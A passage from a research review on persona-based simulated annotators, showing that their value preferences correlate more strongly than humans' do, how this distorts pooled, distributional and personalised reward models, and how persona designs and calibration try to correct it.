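If a tester learned the features separately for each group, the first feature might be length for the humans and caution for the simulated raters, so the two groups' covariances would not be comparable. Even two sets of features that make identical predictions can give different covariances. For example, a tester could replace "warmth" and "length" with their sum and difference, and adjust the weights so that every predicted choice stayed the same. The correlation between the weights would generally change, and the tester could always choose combinations of the original features that made it zero.

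To avoid this problem, the tester can use the fitted weights to predict each rater's score gap on a common set of comparisons, then correlate those gaps across raters. This gives a correlation matrix between comparisons, much like one between survey questions, and it doesn't depend on how the tester combined the features.

Raters may also disagree about which response has more of a feature. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed on 86% of the attribute judgments, but on only 64% of those about factual accuracy.

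Cao and colleagues then fitted weights to predict each model's overall choices from attribute judgments. When they used each model's own judgments, the weights of two models correlated at 0.61 on average. When they used one shared set of judgments for all models, the average was 0.58, so differences in perception explained little of the variation in weights. With shared judgments, however, a rater who fails to notice a factual error will look like one who doesn't care about accuracy.

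Studies have compared humans with models on shared features, but usually at the group level. *DSArena* (2026), which evaluates AI data analysts, takes nine features, such as a shorter runtime, and measures how often human users and three language models choose the analysis with the advantage on each one. It pools the human votes, so it can show that people favor a feature more often than models do, but not which people favor which features.

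### Weights from too few choices

The size of a weight depends on both how much a rater cares about a value and how consistently they choose. A rater with a weight of 1 on traditional values picks the more traditional of two otherwise equal responses 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 3 picks it 95% of the time. If simulated raters have the same priorities as humans but apply them more consistently, all their weights might be three times as large. Their covariances would then be nine times as large, with the same correlations. If some raters are more consistent than others, the correlations can change too.

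It is hard to tell a strong preference from an even stronger one using choices alone. A rater who gives tradition a weight of 4 would pick the more traditional response 98.2% of the time, and a rater who gives it a weight of 8 would do so 99.97% of the time. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, show that because such rates are so close, a simple transformer cannot correctly infer some new people's weights, even from unlimited choices. They also use the time a person takes to decide, which contains information about the strength of the preference.

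A rater whose choices are always consistent has no finite best-fitting weights, because larger weights always fit slightly better. This can easily happen with simulated raters at temperature 0, or with anyone who has made only a few choices. Analysts therefore usually shrink uncertain weights towards zero or the group average. Shrinkage improves predictions, but it can hide real differences between people.

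Suppose the true weights on a feature have a variance of 0.25 across raters. If choices are fairly evenly split and the responses typically differ by one unit of the feature, the sampling error in each rater's estimated weight has a variance of roughly 4 divided by the number of comparisons that rater made.

| Comparisons per rater | True variance | Variance before shrinkage | Variance after shrinkage |
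|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the humans judged 20 comparisons each and the simulated raters judged 1,000, the simulated raters would appear to vary as much as the humans even if they varied little more than half as much. Estimated correlations can be too low or too high. With 20 comparisons per rater, a true correlation of 0.5 between two weights would appear as 0.28 if the analyst shrank each weight separately. It would appear as 0.67 if the analyst shrank them together, because joint shrinkage uses each weight to help estimate the other.

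Giving both groups the same number of comparisons helps, but it isn't enough if one group chooses more consistently. It is better to fit a hierarchical model to each group, which estimates the group's population covariance matrix directly, and to compare those matrices instead of computing covariances from shrunken individual weights.

### People and their simulated twins in PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues compared real people's preferences with those of simulated counterparts. The 530 returning participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another had extra training on everyone's earlier PRISM preferences. The third had similar training plus a small set of learned numbers for each participant. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

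After one response from each model, participants chose the individually trained model 32% of the time, the one trained on pooled preferences 28%, the unmodified one 22% and the prompted one 18%. After full conversations, they rated the individually trained model 5.8 points out of 100 above the unmodified one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so individual training added only about 1.5 points over pooled training.

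Style explained part of these preferences. The two trained models' opening responses were 71 characters longer, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The trained models also flattered participants more, and participants rated flattering models higher even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

Kirk and colleagues created a simulated twin of each participant by giving GPT-4o the participant's demographics, account of how an AI should behave and description of their values. In the first condition, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the second, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. Kirk and colleagues compared the twins' rankings with the participants' using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. As a ceiling, they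 used the agreement between each participant's ranking and the order implied by the same participant's ratings.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs of models in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
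| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The ceiling is high because people gave the ratings and rankings in the same sitting. The second kind of twin also judged different conversations from its human counterpart. But even the twins that read the real conversations were much closer to chance than to the ceiling.

The overall conclusions matched far better. Across all participants, the four models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.99 between humans and the first kind of twin, and at 0.98 between humans and the second. These correlations rest on only four models, and the first kind of twin reversed the order of the top two. Still, a developer testing whether preference training helped would have reached the right answer.

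PRISM-X doesn't test covariance structure. Kendall's τ measures whether a twin agrees with its own human counterpart, and the 0.99 figure measures agreement on averages. A simulator could score poorly on the first and well on the second whether or not its correlations were right. A researcher could use the released data to check whether people who favour a model in one kind of conversation also favour it in another, and whether twins do so to the same degree. But everyone wrote their own prompts, so this would mostly show who consistently prefers a model's style.

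The twins also had a strong position bias, which would complicate such an analysis. The second kind of twin ranked the first model shown as best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people did so 24% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so the bias would act like noise and could hide over-correlation.

Conversations varied less between twins than between people. The twins tended to choose familiar debates such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion and Israel–Palestine. The twins were also more flattering. In human conversations, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other, but when a twin became more flattering, the model became less so. Kirk and colleagues point out that GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, so newer methods might do better.

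### Learning from a rater's earlier choices

An annotator's past judgments may be more useful than a profile. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32 trained annotators who compared responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. Showing a model some of an annotator's earlier judgments and related data improved its predictions by up to 9.9 percentage points. The annotators' spoken explanations helped most, while logs of how they used the interface often made the predictions worse.

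Ten of the annotators judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. Those who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). A habit like this can make labels correlate even when the values behind them are unrelated.

Tests that use ratings have the same problem. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ratings with those that 321 Japanese students had given to AI feedback on their biology answers. With no examples in the prompt, many models' ratings correlated with the real ones at only about 0.1. The best correlation was 0.48 when the prompt included six of the student's other evaluations. Some of that gain may come from learning how generously a student rates in general, rather than what the student values in feedback.

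### Amazon reviewers

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) places people and simulated raters in the same preference space. It uses a Bradley–Terry model to learn a list of numbers describing the tastes of each of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers, then places language-model personas in that space based on their reactions to a set of products. Some personas are grounded, meaning they start from a real reviewer's history.

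Grounding brought the distribution of personas much closer to that of real people, but the personas still covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real preference space. Coverage normally means the share of real people with at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close the real person is to other real people.

Personas within a group were also too alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two people whose tastes point in the same direction, was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real reviewers. If we ignore differences in how strong people's tastes are, one minus the average similarity is the variance within the group. By that measure, the personas had 2% to 19% of the human variation. Yet they ranked individual products with 0.72 to 0.85 accuracy, so testing only single items would have missed the problem.

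The method may explain part of the gap. The reviewers' positions come from their own histories, while the personas' positions come from reactions to test products, and noise in the reviewers' histories could make real people look more different from each other than they are. The results are also about products, and someone's taste in headphones may have little to do with how they would judge two answers about euthanasia. Finally, the figures show that the personas vary too little, but not whether their remaining variation has the right correlations.

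### Agreement among AI raters

If simulated raters nearly always agree, their judgments have little variation to correlate. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six language models judge 300 pairs of responses to academic questions. Pairs of students agreed 78% of the time on average, and pairs of models 93%. When there are two options, the rate at which two raters disagree is twice the average variance of a label. Ignoring ties, the models' labels therefore had about a third of the variance of the students' labels.

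Ties can account for some gaps between how often models agree and how often people do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two models agreed on 74% of pairs of conversations, while human annotators agreed on 47%. But the annotators called 22% of the pairs ties, and the models called only 0.6% and 7.4% ties.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), humans and models that had no personas of their own judged coding answers from the viewpoint of a described user. With ordinary prompts, both groups agreed among themselves more than 90% of the time. With prompts personalised for the user, the models agreed every time and the humans only 40% of the time. This is the largest gap in any of these studies, but it comes from 30 comparisons between models and 24 between humans. The human annotators also found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed long answers.

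Models also seem to share their errors. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that averaging ratings from more people brought the average much closer to the wider group's opinion, while averaging ratings from several models helped only a little.

Models do not always agree with each other more than people do. The 21 models in JudgeProfile agreed on 74% of pairs overall, close to the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their human annotators, though on different material. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two people agreed on 70% of 204 comparisons. A model that sampled responses according to its own probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one, reproduced how often two people would disagree. Like AlpacaFarm's random label flips, this sampling matches the amount of disagreement but not which disagreements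 occur together.

None of these studies compares the covariance of people's weights with that of their simulated counterparts' weights, so there is almost no direct evidence on value-laden preference labels. The human half of this comparison is feasible. Movva and colleagues have already fitted separate weights for individual annotators in Community Alignment, which improved predictions of held-out choices. The YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues would be better, because its participants faced far more of the same choices. With access to the individual answers, a tester could write a persona for each participant, give a model the same 20 choices, and compare the human and simulated covariance matrices.

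## What reward models learn from simulated annotators

Reward models trained on simulated labels differ in how much they retain about individual annotators. A pooled reward model gives each response a single score. A distributional model estimates how much people's scores for a response vary, and a personalised model estimates separate scores for each user. Over-correlation does limited damage to pooled models but directly distorts what distributional and personalised models learn.

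### Trading caution for candour

Suppose people's preferences between AI responses depend on the weights they give to two values, candour and caution. Each weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean weight is 0.5 for candour and 0 for caution, so the average person likes candour and is neutral about caution. The correlation between the two weights is 0.2 among humans and 0.8 among simulated annotators. These figures are invented, and the harms that follow are derived from them rather than measured.

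A developer is considering a change that would make a response one unit more candid and one unit less cautious. Its value to a person is their weight on candour minus their weight on caution:

$$d = w_{\text{candour}} - w_{\text{caution}} \sim N(0.5,\; 2-2r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the weights. The average person gains 0.5 whatever the correlation. But the standard deviation of $d$ is 1.26 among the humans and 0.63 among the simulated annotators. People with a negative $d$ are worse off, and they make up 35% of the humans but only 21% of the simulated annotators.

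| Change to the response | Humans worse off | Simulated annotators worse off |
|---|---|---|
| More candour | 31% | 31% |
| More caution | 50% | 50% |
| More of both | 37% | 40% |
| More candour, less caution | 35% | 21% |

The simulator makes no errors when only one value changes, so a test that used only such comparisons would miss the problem. Its errors are largest when the developer has to trade one value for the other.

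### Pooled reward models

A reward model trained on pooled labels can learn only from the share of annotators who prefer each response in each comparison. If simulated annotators match the human share in every comparison, the model will be the same as one trained on human labels, no matter how wrong the correlations between the simulated annotators' answers are.

In the candour example, though, the correlation between values changes one of the shares. If all annotators chose the response that suited them better, 65% of the humans and 79% of the simulated annotators would choose the changed response. A pooled model would score that response 0.64 points higher than the other with human labels and 1.30 points higher with simulated ones.

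Real choices are partly random, which makes the difference smaller. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 59% of the human labels and 61% of the simulated ones would favour the change, giving leads of 0.38 and 0.46. Over-correlation therefore harms a pooled model more when the simulated annotators also choose more consistently than people do.

Pooling can distort the average weights too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that if the differences between responses are normally distributed, a standard pooled model learns weights proportional to

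$$E\big[v(w)\,w\big], \qquad v(w) = E_X\big[\sigma'(X^{\top}w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is one person's weights, $X$ is the difference between two responses on each value, and $v(w)$ measures how unpredictable that person's choices are. Someone with strong preferences chooses predictably, so their weights count for less.

The pooled model's weights depend on how strongly people's values are correlated. Suppose responses differ independently on candour and caution, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. For every 1 point of weight on candour, the pooled model would put about −0.02 on caution with human labels and −0.10 with simulated ones, even though the average person is neutral about caution. A strong correlation produces more people who care a lot about both values, and the formula discounts them, which leaves more influence to people who like candour but not caution.

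Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator that would avoid this error. It replaces the usual training objective with one that counts only how often the model's ranking of two responses agrees with the label. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the response with the higher average value. In the candour example, the sign estimator would therefore give caution a weight of zero at either correlation, given enough data.

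Lopsided populations are harder. In an example from the same paper, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point, and the rest prefer the other by at least 3. When the minority's preference is 3 points, the second option has the higher average value, but a standard pooled model chooses the first. The sign estimator would too, because 53% of the labels would favour the first option.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives another case where training on pooled preferences fails to favour the responses with the highest average value. One group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but pooled training favours medium ones. The paper also proves that the pooled ranking can depend on which other responses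 appear in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. A fair comparison of human and simulated labels should therefore use the same pairs of responses.

All of this assumes that the simulated annotators have the right average weights, and the evidence for that is mixed. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that people and their simulated twins had similar preferences for longer, more specific and more flattering responses, but only the people favoured models that behaved like a friend. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins overestimated how much their human counterparts valued several workplace features, including sustainability and collaboration, and underestimated how much they valued career development. Errors like these change the shares directly, so they would harm even a pooled model.

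### Distributional reward models

A distributional model is meant to preserve the disagreement that a pooled model averages away. A developer might use one to reject any change that leaves more than a quarter of people worse off. In the candour example, if the model had learned the simulated correlation instead of the human one, the developer would accept a change they should have rejected. About 350,000 of every million users would be worse off, when the developer expected about 210,000.

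The simulated annotators also understate how much those people lose. Humans who are worse off lose an average of 0.85 points, compared with 0.36 for simulated annotators who are worse off. Across the whole population, the humans' total losses are nearly four times as large.

To find these losses, the developer needs to know the spread of people's scores for each response and how the scores for the two responses vary together.

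Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels can't reveal even the average reward when people's preferences differ. Pairing each label with another from the same user allows an approximate correction, because the pairs contain information about how much users differ, which partly determines the error in a pooled model. But if the pairs came from annotators whose answers are too strongly correlated, the correction would also be wrong.

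They also describe a training method that would learn the best single policy for a mixed population, given enough data. It requires feedback from every type of user on every comparison, and learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. Simulated annotators make such data much cheaper to collect, which could make the method tempting. But if the simulated annotators' answers are too similar, the method would learn from comparisons on which real people disagree. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

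### Personalised reward models

A personalised model has to guess much of what a user wants from a few choices. Suppose a user's choices show that their weight on candour is two standard deviations above average. The model can use the correlation between the values to predict their weight on caution:

$$E[\text{caution}\mid \text{candour}=+2] = 2r, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = 1-r^2$$

where both weights are measured from their averages. With the human correlation of 0.2, the prediction is 0.4 and the remaining variance is 0.96. With the simulated correlation of 0.8, the prediction is 1.6 and the remaining variance is 0.36. The second model is wrong and also too confident. It puts the chance that this user likes caution at 99.6%, but only 66% of real people with the same weight on candour do.

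| | Human correlation | No correlation assumed | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight on caution | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Variance the model expects | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Actual mean squared error for such users | 0.96 | 1.12 | 2.40 |
| Mean squared error across all users | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

Learning the simulated correlation is worse here than assuming no correlation. When a reward model uses one weight to predict another and the human correlation is positive, a simulated correlation helps only if it is positive and less than twice the human one. In two of the survey tests described earlier, the average simulated correlation was 1.6 and 1.9 times the human average, close to this limit. Those tests measured survey answers rather than weights on values in AI responses, and random error in the human answers may have inflated the ratios.

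More choices from the user would gradually correct the model. But suppose the user's true weight on caution is one standard deviation below average. After about 20 choices between responses that differ by one unit of caution, a model that started from the human correlation would estimate this weight at roughly −0.76. A model that started from the simulated correlation would estimate it at −0.07 and treat the user as neutral.

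Personalised systems can learn a wrong correlation in several ways. *LoRe* (2025) describes each user by weights on a small set of shared scoring functions, much as Barreto and colleagues do. In the candour example, a single direction, on which people like both candour and caution or neither, accounts for 90% of the variation among simulated annotators but 60% among humans. A developer who checked the model on simulated users might conclude that one direction was enough. The model could not then represent anyone who liked candour much more than average and caution much less.

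*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes users in a similar way and measures how uncertain its predictions for a new user are, so that it can learn from as few answers as possible. A system like this that started with the simulated correlation would treat the user's weight on caution as nearly known once it had learned their weight on candour, and might never ask the questions that would reveal the mistake.

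Some systems assume the correlations between users' weights instead of learning them from data. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, assumes in one version that a user's departures from the average are uncorrelated. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts with the same expected weight on every value and requires the weights to add up to 1, which builds in slightly negative correlations when there are many values. These assumptions probably aren't accurate, but they keep a simulator's correlations out of the starting estimate. If a model learned its features from simulated labels, wrong correlations could still affect those features.

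### Pluralism and unusual combinations of views

A model can meet the usual standard of distributional pluralism and still get trade-offs wrong. A city consulting such a model about car-free streets might correctly estimate support for cleaner air and for easy parking, but underestimate how many people would object to giving up one for the other.

Steerable pluralism could fail differently. A user who asks for much more candour would also get much more caution, because the two are correlated in the simulated data. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether steering moves a model's answers closer to those of the people it is meant to represent, and including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way. In the candour example, the tester should also measure caution, since the steering would look successful if only candour were measured.

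Suppose a developer pursuing Overton pluralism wants a model to present every combination of views that at least 10% of people hold. In the first section's example of two yes/no questions, each of the two mixed combinations had 20% support among humans but 5% among simulated annotators. A developer relying on the simulated annotators would leave out both. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of human-supported positions that a model presents, and validity as the share of the model's positions that have human support. This model would have perfect validity but 50% coverage.

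People with unusual combinations of values lose the most. In the candour example, 44% of humans are above average on one value and below average on the other, compared with 20% of simulated annotators. The relative gap is far wider for stronger preferences. About 1 in 70 humans is at least one standard deviation above average on candour and at least one below on caution, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulated annotators. A developer with 1,000 simulated annotators would probably have nobody who wanted blunt answers with few warnings, while 1,000 humans would include about 15.

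These consequences for pluralism are all derived rather than measured. They also depend on the assumption of a normal distribution, especially the figures for rare combinations. Measuring them would require training one copy of a reward model on human labels and another on simulated labels, then testing both on people with known, unusual preferences.

### Training on synthetic preferences

Some evidence suggests that synthetic preferences can produce a personalised model that real people like. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to infer what a user wants from a few of their earlier choices. Their three datasets contain more than a million synthetic preferences. For the dataset on general questions, they created 1,500 personas that differed in age, gender and location.

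They then tested this model on 50 real people. Each person made nine choices, which the model used to personalise its answers to 11 new questions. People preferred these answers to the original Llama model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate responses in the synthetic data 72% of the time. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so these factors are unlikely to explain the result.

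Some of the benefit may have come from preference training rather than personalisation, as most of it did in PRISM-X. The human study had no pooled model for comparison. With simulated judges, a preference-trained model without personalisation beat the original 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the personalised one. Giving the model another person's nine choices would have shown how much the participant's own choices mattered.

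The way Singh and colleagues built their personas may also have reduced over-correlation. If a persona didn't contain enough information to choose between two responses, they had a language model pick one at random and add a detail to the persona that would explain the choice, such as the person's diet or how they like to travel. Labels became much more consistent, with the typical split going from roughly 66/34 to 97/3 when the same persona judged the same pair repeatedly.

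Unlike AlpacaFarm's random label flips, these random choices become lasting features of a simulated person. They add variation that the original demographics can't explain, and probably weaken the correlations between preferences on different topics. Singh and colleagues argue that the method allows any combination of preferences, including ones a language model wouldn't normally produce. If so, their data would be closer to the column with no correlation in the candour example than to the one with the simulated correlation. But they also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, and they didn't compare their correlations with human ones.

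The paper's synthetic preferences cover topics such as travel and podcasts. It deliberately leaves out political and other value-laden questions because they could reinforce biases. On PRISM, which does include such questions, its method predicted people's choices with 83% accuracy, compared with 62% for a pooled method. In this test the method appears to have learned from PRISM's human ratings, so the result supports the method more than the use of synthetic data.

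In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (August 2026), Jian, Mou and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly and found an advantage for the human ones. They trained five small models on Anthropic's HH dataset with either human labels or labels from a GPT model, then asked each model to simulate how groups of people from 59 countries would answer 160 World Values Survey questions. In most comparisons, models trained on human labels matched the real answer distributions at least as closely as those trained on GPT labels.

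Preference training with either type of label usually didn't improve the model, so the human labels mainly did less damage than the GPT labels. The human labels also didn't consistently make accuracy more equal across countries. The GPT-labelled dataset was a cleaned version of the original, so the two may have differed in more than the source of their labels.

The measured harm concerns marginal distributions within groups, not correlations, and the GPT annotator didn't simulate particular people. The result therefore can't show whether annotators with personas would do better, or whether a wrong covariance structure contributed to the loss of accuracy.

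Human labels don't guarantee a good personalised model either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised responses had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, about the same as stronger language-model judges, including GPT-5.4. Even trained human annotators agreed only moderately about how well a response suited someone else.

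Simulated labels may also contain too little information about individuals. He and colleagues tested 64 ways of showing a model a particular annotator's earlier work on each of two tasks. On average, the model was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a generic judge for harmlessness and 1.4 points for helpfulness. A personalised reward model trained on such labels might mostly learn the generic judge's preferences.

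### Digital twins as ground truth

Researchers also use simulated people, or digital twins, to test methods for handling disagreement. They can ask a twin about thousands of responses and calculate a population's average preference, which is impossible to observe directly in people. But a method that works for twins may not work for people if people disagree with each other in different ways than twins do.

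Aouad and colleagues tested their sign estimator on 200 digital twins, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response over another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each twin's preferences and treated the average of these weights as the truth.

They then generated individual choices from the fitted weights and tried to recover the average weights from those choices. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° for a standard pooled model and 41° for the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relationship. The pooled model disagreed with the true average on about 13% of comparisons, and the sign estimator on under 8%. The twins' preferences weren't perfectly symmetrical, so the sign estimator can tolerate some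 departure from its main assumption.

These results measure how well the method recovers the average preference of 200 simulated people. Aouad and colleagues report that twins built from the same survey can predict a person's held-out answers with about 88% accuracy, but that doesn't establish that the twins' preferences between AI responses vary together as people's do. When the researchers artificially increased the differences between the twins, the sign estimator's advantage grew, so the original test may have understated its benefit if people differ more than twins do.

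A wrong covariance structure could also change which method performs best. Aouad and colleagues compared the sign estimator with a method that sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each. The sorting method did best with two groups and worse with three or five, and the sign estimator outperformed it in every case. If the twins differ mainly along one dimension, two groups may describe them well. People who disagree along several dimensions might need more groups, and the sorting method could do better or worse on them. The test didn't vary the correlations, so it doesn't show whether they affect the comparison.

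Some tests use much simpler artificial populations. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) assigns 60 simulated raters to three equal groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Raters follow their group's preference 80–85% of the time. This is a reasonable way to check whether a method can find known groups. But raters within a group differ only by chance, so the test favours methods that assume a few distinct groups.

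Wu and Bodhwani warn that a plausible synthetic persona isn't equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that creating many personas doesn't reveal how common each kind of person is. It also doesn't reveal how people's preferences are correlated. A researcher could partly address this by repeating a test on several artificial populations with the same average preferences but different correlations. If the best method differed between populations, the researcher would need human data to choose a method.

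PRISM-X provides a rare direct check because real people and their simulated twins evaluated the same methods. The twins agreed with people that preference training helped, but one of the two kinds of twin ranked pooled training above individual training. This comparison matters most for a personalised system, although the difference in people's own rankings wasn't statistically significant.

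## Correcting the correlations in simulated data

Developers who find that simulated answers are too strongly correlated can try to correct the correlations. Some corrections need only published percentages, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans who support a policy. Others need individual people's answers to several questions, or preference labels from the people the simulated annotators represent. Several of these methods improve the scores that developers usually check but leave the correlations wrong.

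### Over-correlation in three US surveys

Geonwoo Bang, Dongho Kim and Moohong Min used three surveys to test how much percentages alone can achieve in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026). The first asked 622 online workers about climate policy, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and asked most of them again ten days later. The second consisted of 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

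Each persona listed a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows each simulated statistic divided by the human one, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Correlation across topics | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ten-day panel | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
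| Qwen3.8-27B, spending survey | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 4 26B, ten-day panel | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B, spending survey | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ten-day panel | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Opinions on unrelated topics were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated people as among real ones. Correlations within a topic were too strong by a smaller factor, 1.2 to 2.4 on the first two surveys. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on every measure, so using a more capable model did not fix the problem. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more uniform.

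Random error in the human answers explains only part of GPT-6.1 Sol's excess. Its answers were 1.38 times as reliable as the humans'. If error affects all questions about equally, correcting both sets of correlations for it would lower the ratio from 4.65 to about 3.4.

### Matching percentages and adding noise

Calibration adjusts the simulated answers to each question until the percentages match a published table, but this isn't enough to correct the correlations. In the 45/5/5/45 population from the first section, both questions already have the right percentages, so calibration would change nothing.

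On the ten-day panel, matching the overall percentages left correlations across topics at 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Matching the percentages separately among Democrats, independents and Republicans lowered these figures to 1.21 and 2.03. Matching by party removes the exaggerated gap between parties, but it can't correct how opinions go together among members of the same party. Those links matter because when Bang, Kim and Min drew each answer independently from the percentages for the person's party, without a language model, correlations across topics were only 0.49 times the human level.

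Developers also try raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a backstory. With Qwen, most of these remedies, combined with party calibration, brought correlations across topics to between 0.86 and 1.06 times the human level. But the test-retest reliability of personas given these remedies was only 33% to 59% of the human figure. On the ten-day panel, real people crossed the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% for the simulated people. A researcher who surveyed the simulated people twice would therefore see a lot of opinion change that never happened.

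Noise weakened the correlations in the simulated answers without making the simulated people's underlying views more varied. When Bang, Kim and Min made the simulated people answer about as consistently as real people do, the Frobenius distance from the human correlations rose from between 1.46 and 1.87 to between 2.24 and 2.54. The distance between two human samples was 1.10. A tester can detect this noise by asking each simulated person the same questions twice, which requires new human data only if the tester wants a human benchmark.

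Noise can also hide over-correlation in personas whose correlations nobody has tried to correct. After calibration to the overall percentages, Qwen's plain personas were 62% as reliable as humans. Correcting for this lower reliability would raise their ratio from 1.54 to about 2.5.

### Giving simulated people stable differences

Bang, Kim and Min's alternative is to give each simulated person lasting traits that cut across party lines. They draw three sets of traits at random, without looking at the real person's answers:

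- **Political engagement.** A quarter of personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do.
- **Values.** Each of six values, such as tradition or personal success, is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the person.
- **Departures from the party line.** On taxes, for example, a persona's views might be "noticeably more conservative than most people who share your general politics".

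Highly engaged personas hold their party's usual view on every topic, those with medium engagement on about 48% of topics, and those with low engagement on 19%. This builds in Converse's finding that engaged people's opinions are more constrained.

The next step, sharpening, makes each persona's answers more consistent. If the model gives answer $k$ a probability $p_k$, the sharpened probability is

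$$\tilde p_k \propto p_k^{1/\tau}$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.15. A 60/40 split between two answers becomes about 94/6, and the chance of getting the same answer twice rises from 52% to 88%. Without the added traits, sharpening makes over-correlation worse.

The last step is calibration. Suppose 30% of simulated people choose the lowest answer and another 30% choose the second lowest, but the published table puts 40% at the lowest. The method moves a third of the probability on the second-lowest answer to the lowest. It keeps the personas in the same order on each question, which preserves most of the links between questions, but it adds some randomness. In 16 of 36 comparisons, this randomness prevented another type of persona from reaching 90% of human reliability, however much the researchers sharpened its answers.

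The next table compares the new personas with the best alternative at 90% of human reliability. It shows the typical error per correlation, calculated from the paper's Frobenius distances after removing the sampling error between two groups of real people.

| Survey and model | Best alternative | New personas |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day panel, Qwen | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.14 | 0.10 |
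| Spending survey, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Ten-day panel, Gemma | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Spending survey, Gemma | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The new personas had the smallest error in every case, though in the last case they did so in only 76% of resamples. The remaining errors are large relative to the correlations between people's political opinions, which were typically only 0.20 in Suchecki and Florès's European test.

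Most of the improvement came from the departures from the party line. Replacing all the new traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's distance on the ten-day panel from 1.68 to 2.10, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the gain. Bang, Kim and Min also applied the same random departures numerically to the plain personas' answers, without mentioning them to the model. At 90% of human reliability, this produced most of the gain with Qwen (a distance of 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the new personas and 2.51 for the plain ones) but almost none with Gemma.

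The result with Qwen suggests that the method weakens correlations largely by adding stable, independent variation. The method includes no information about which unusual combinations of views are more common than others. Someone who disagrees with their party on taxes may well disagree with it on bank regulation too, but the method draws the two disagreements independently.

The correction also depends on knowing the topics in advance. When the personas described departures on only three of the five topics, correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level, about the same as with plain personas. This is a serious limitation for preference labels, because chatbot users can raise any topic. A tester can check for the problem by including questions on topics the personas don't mention.

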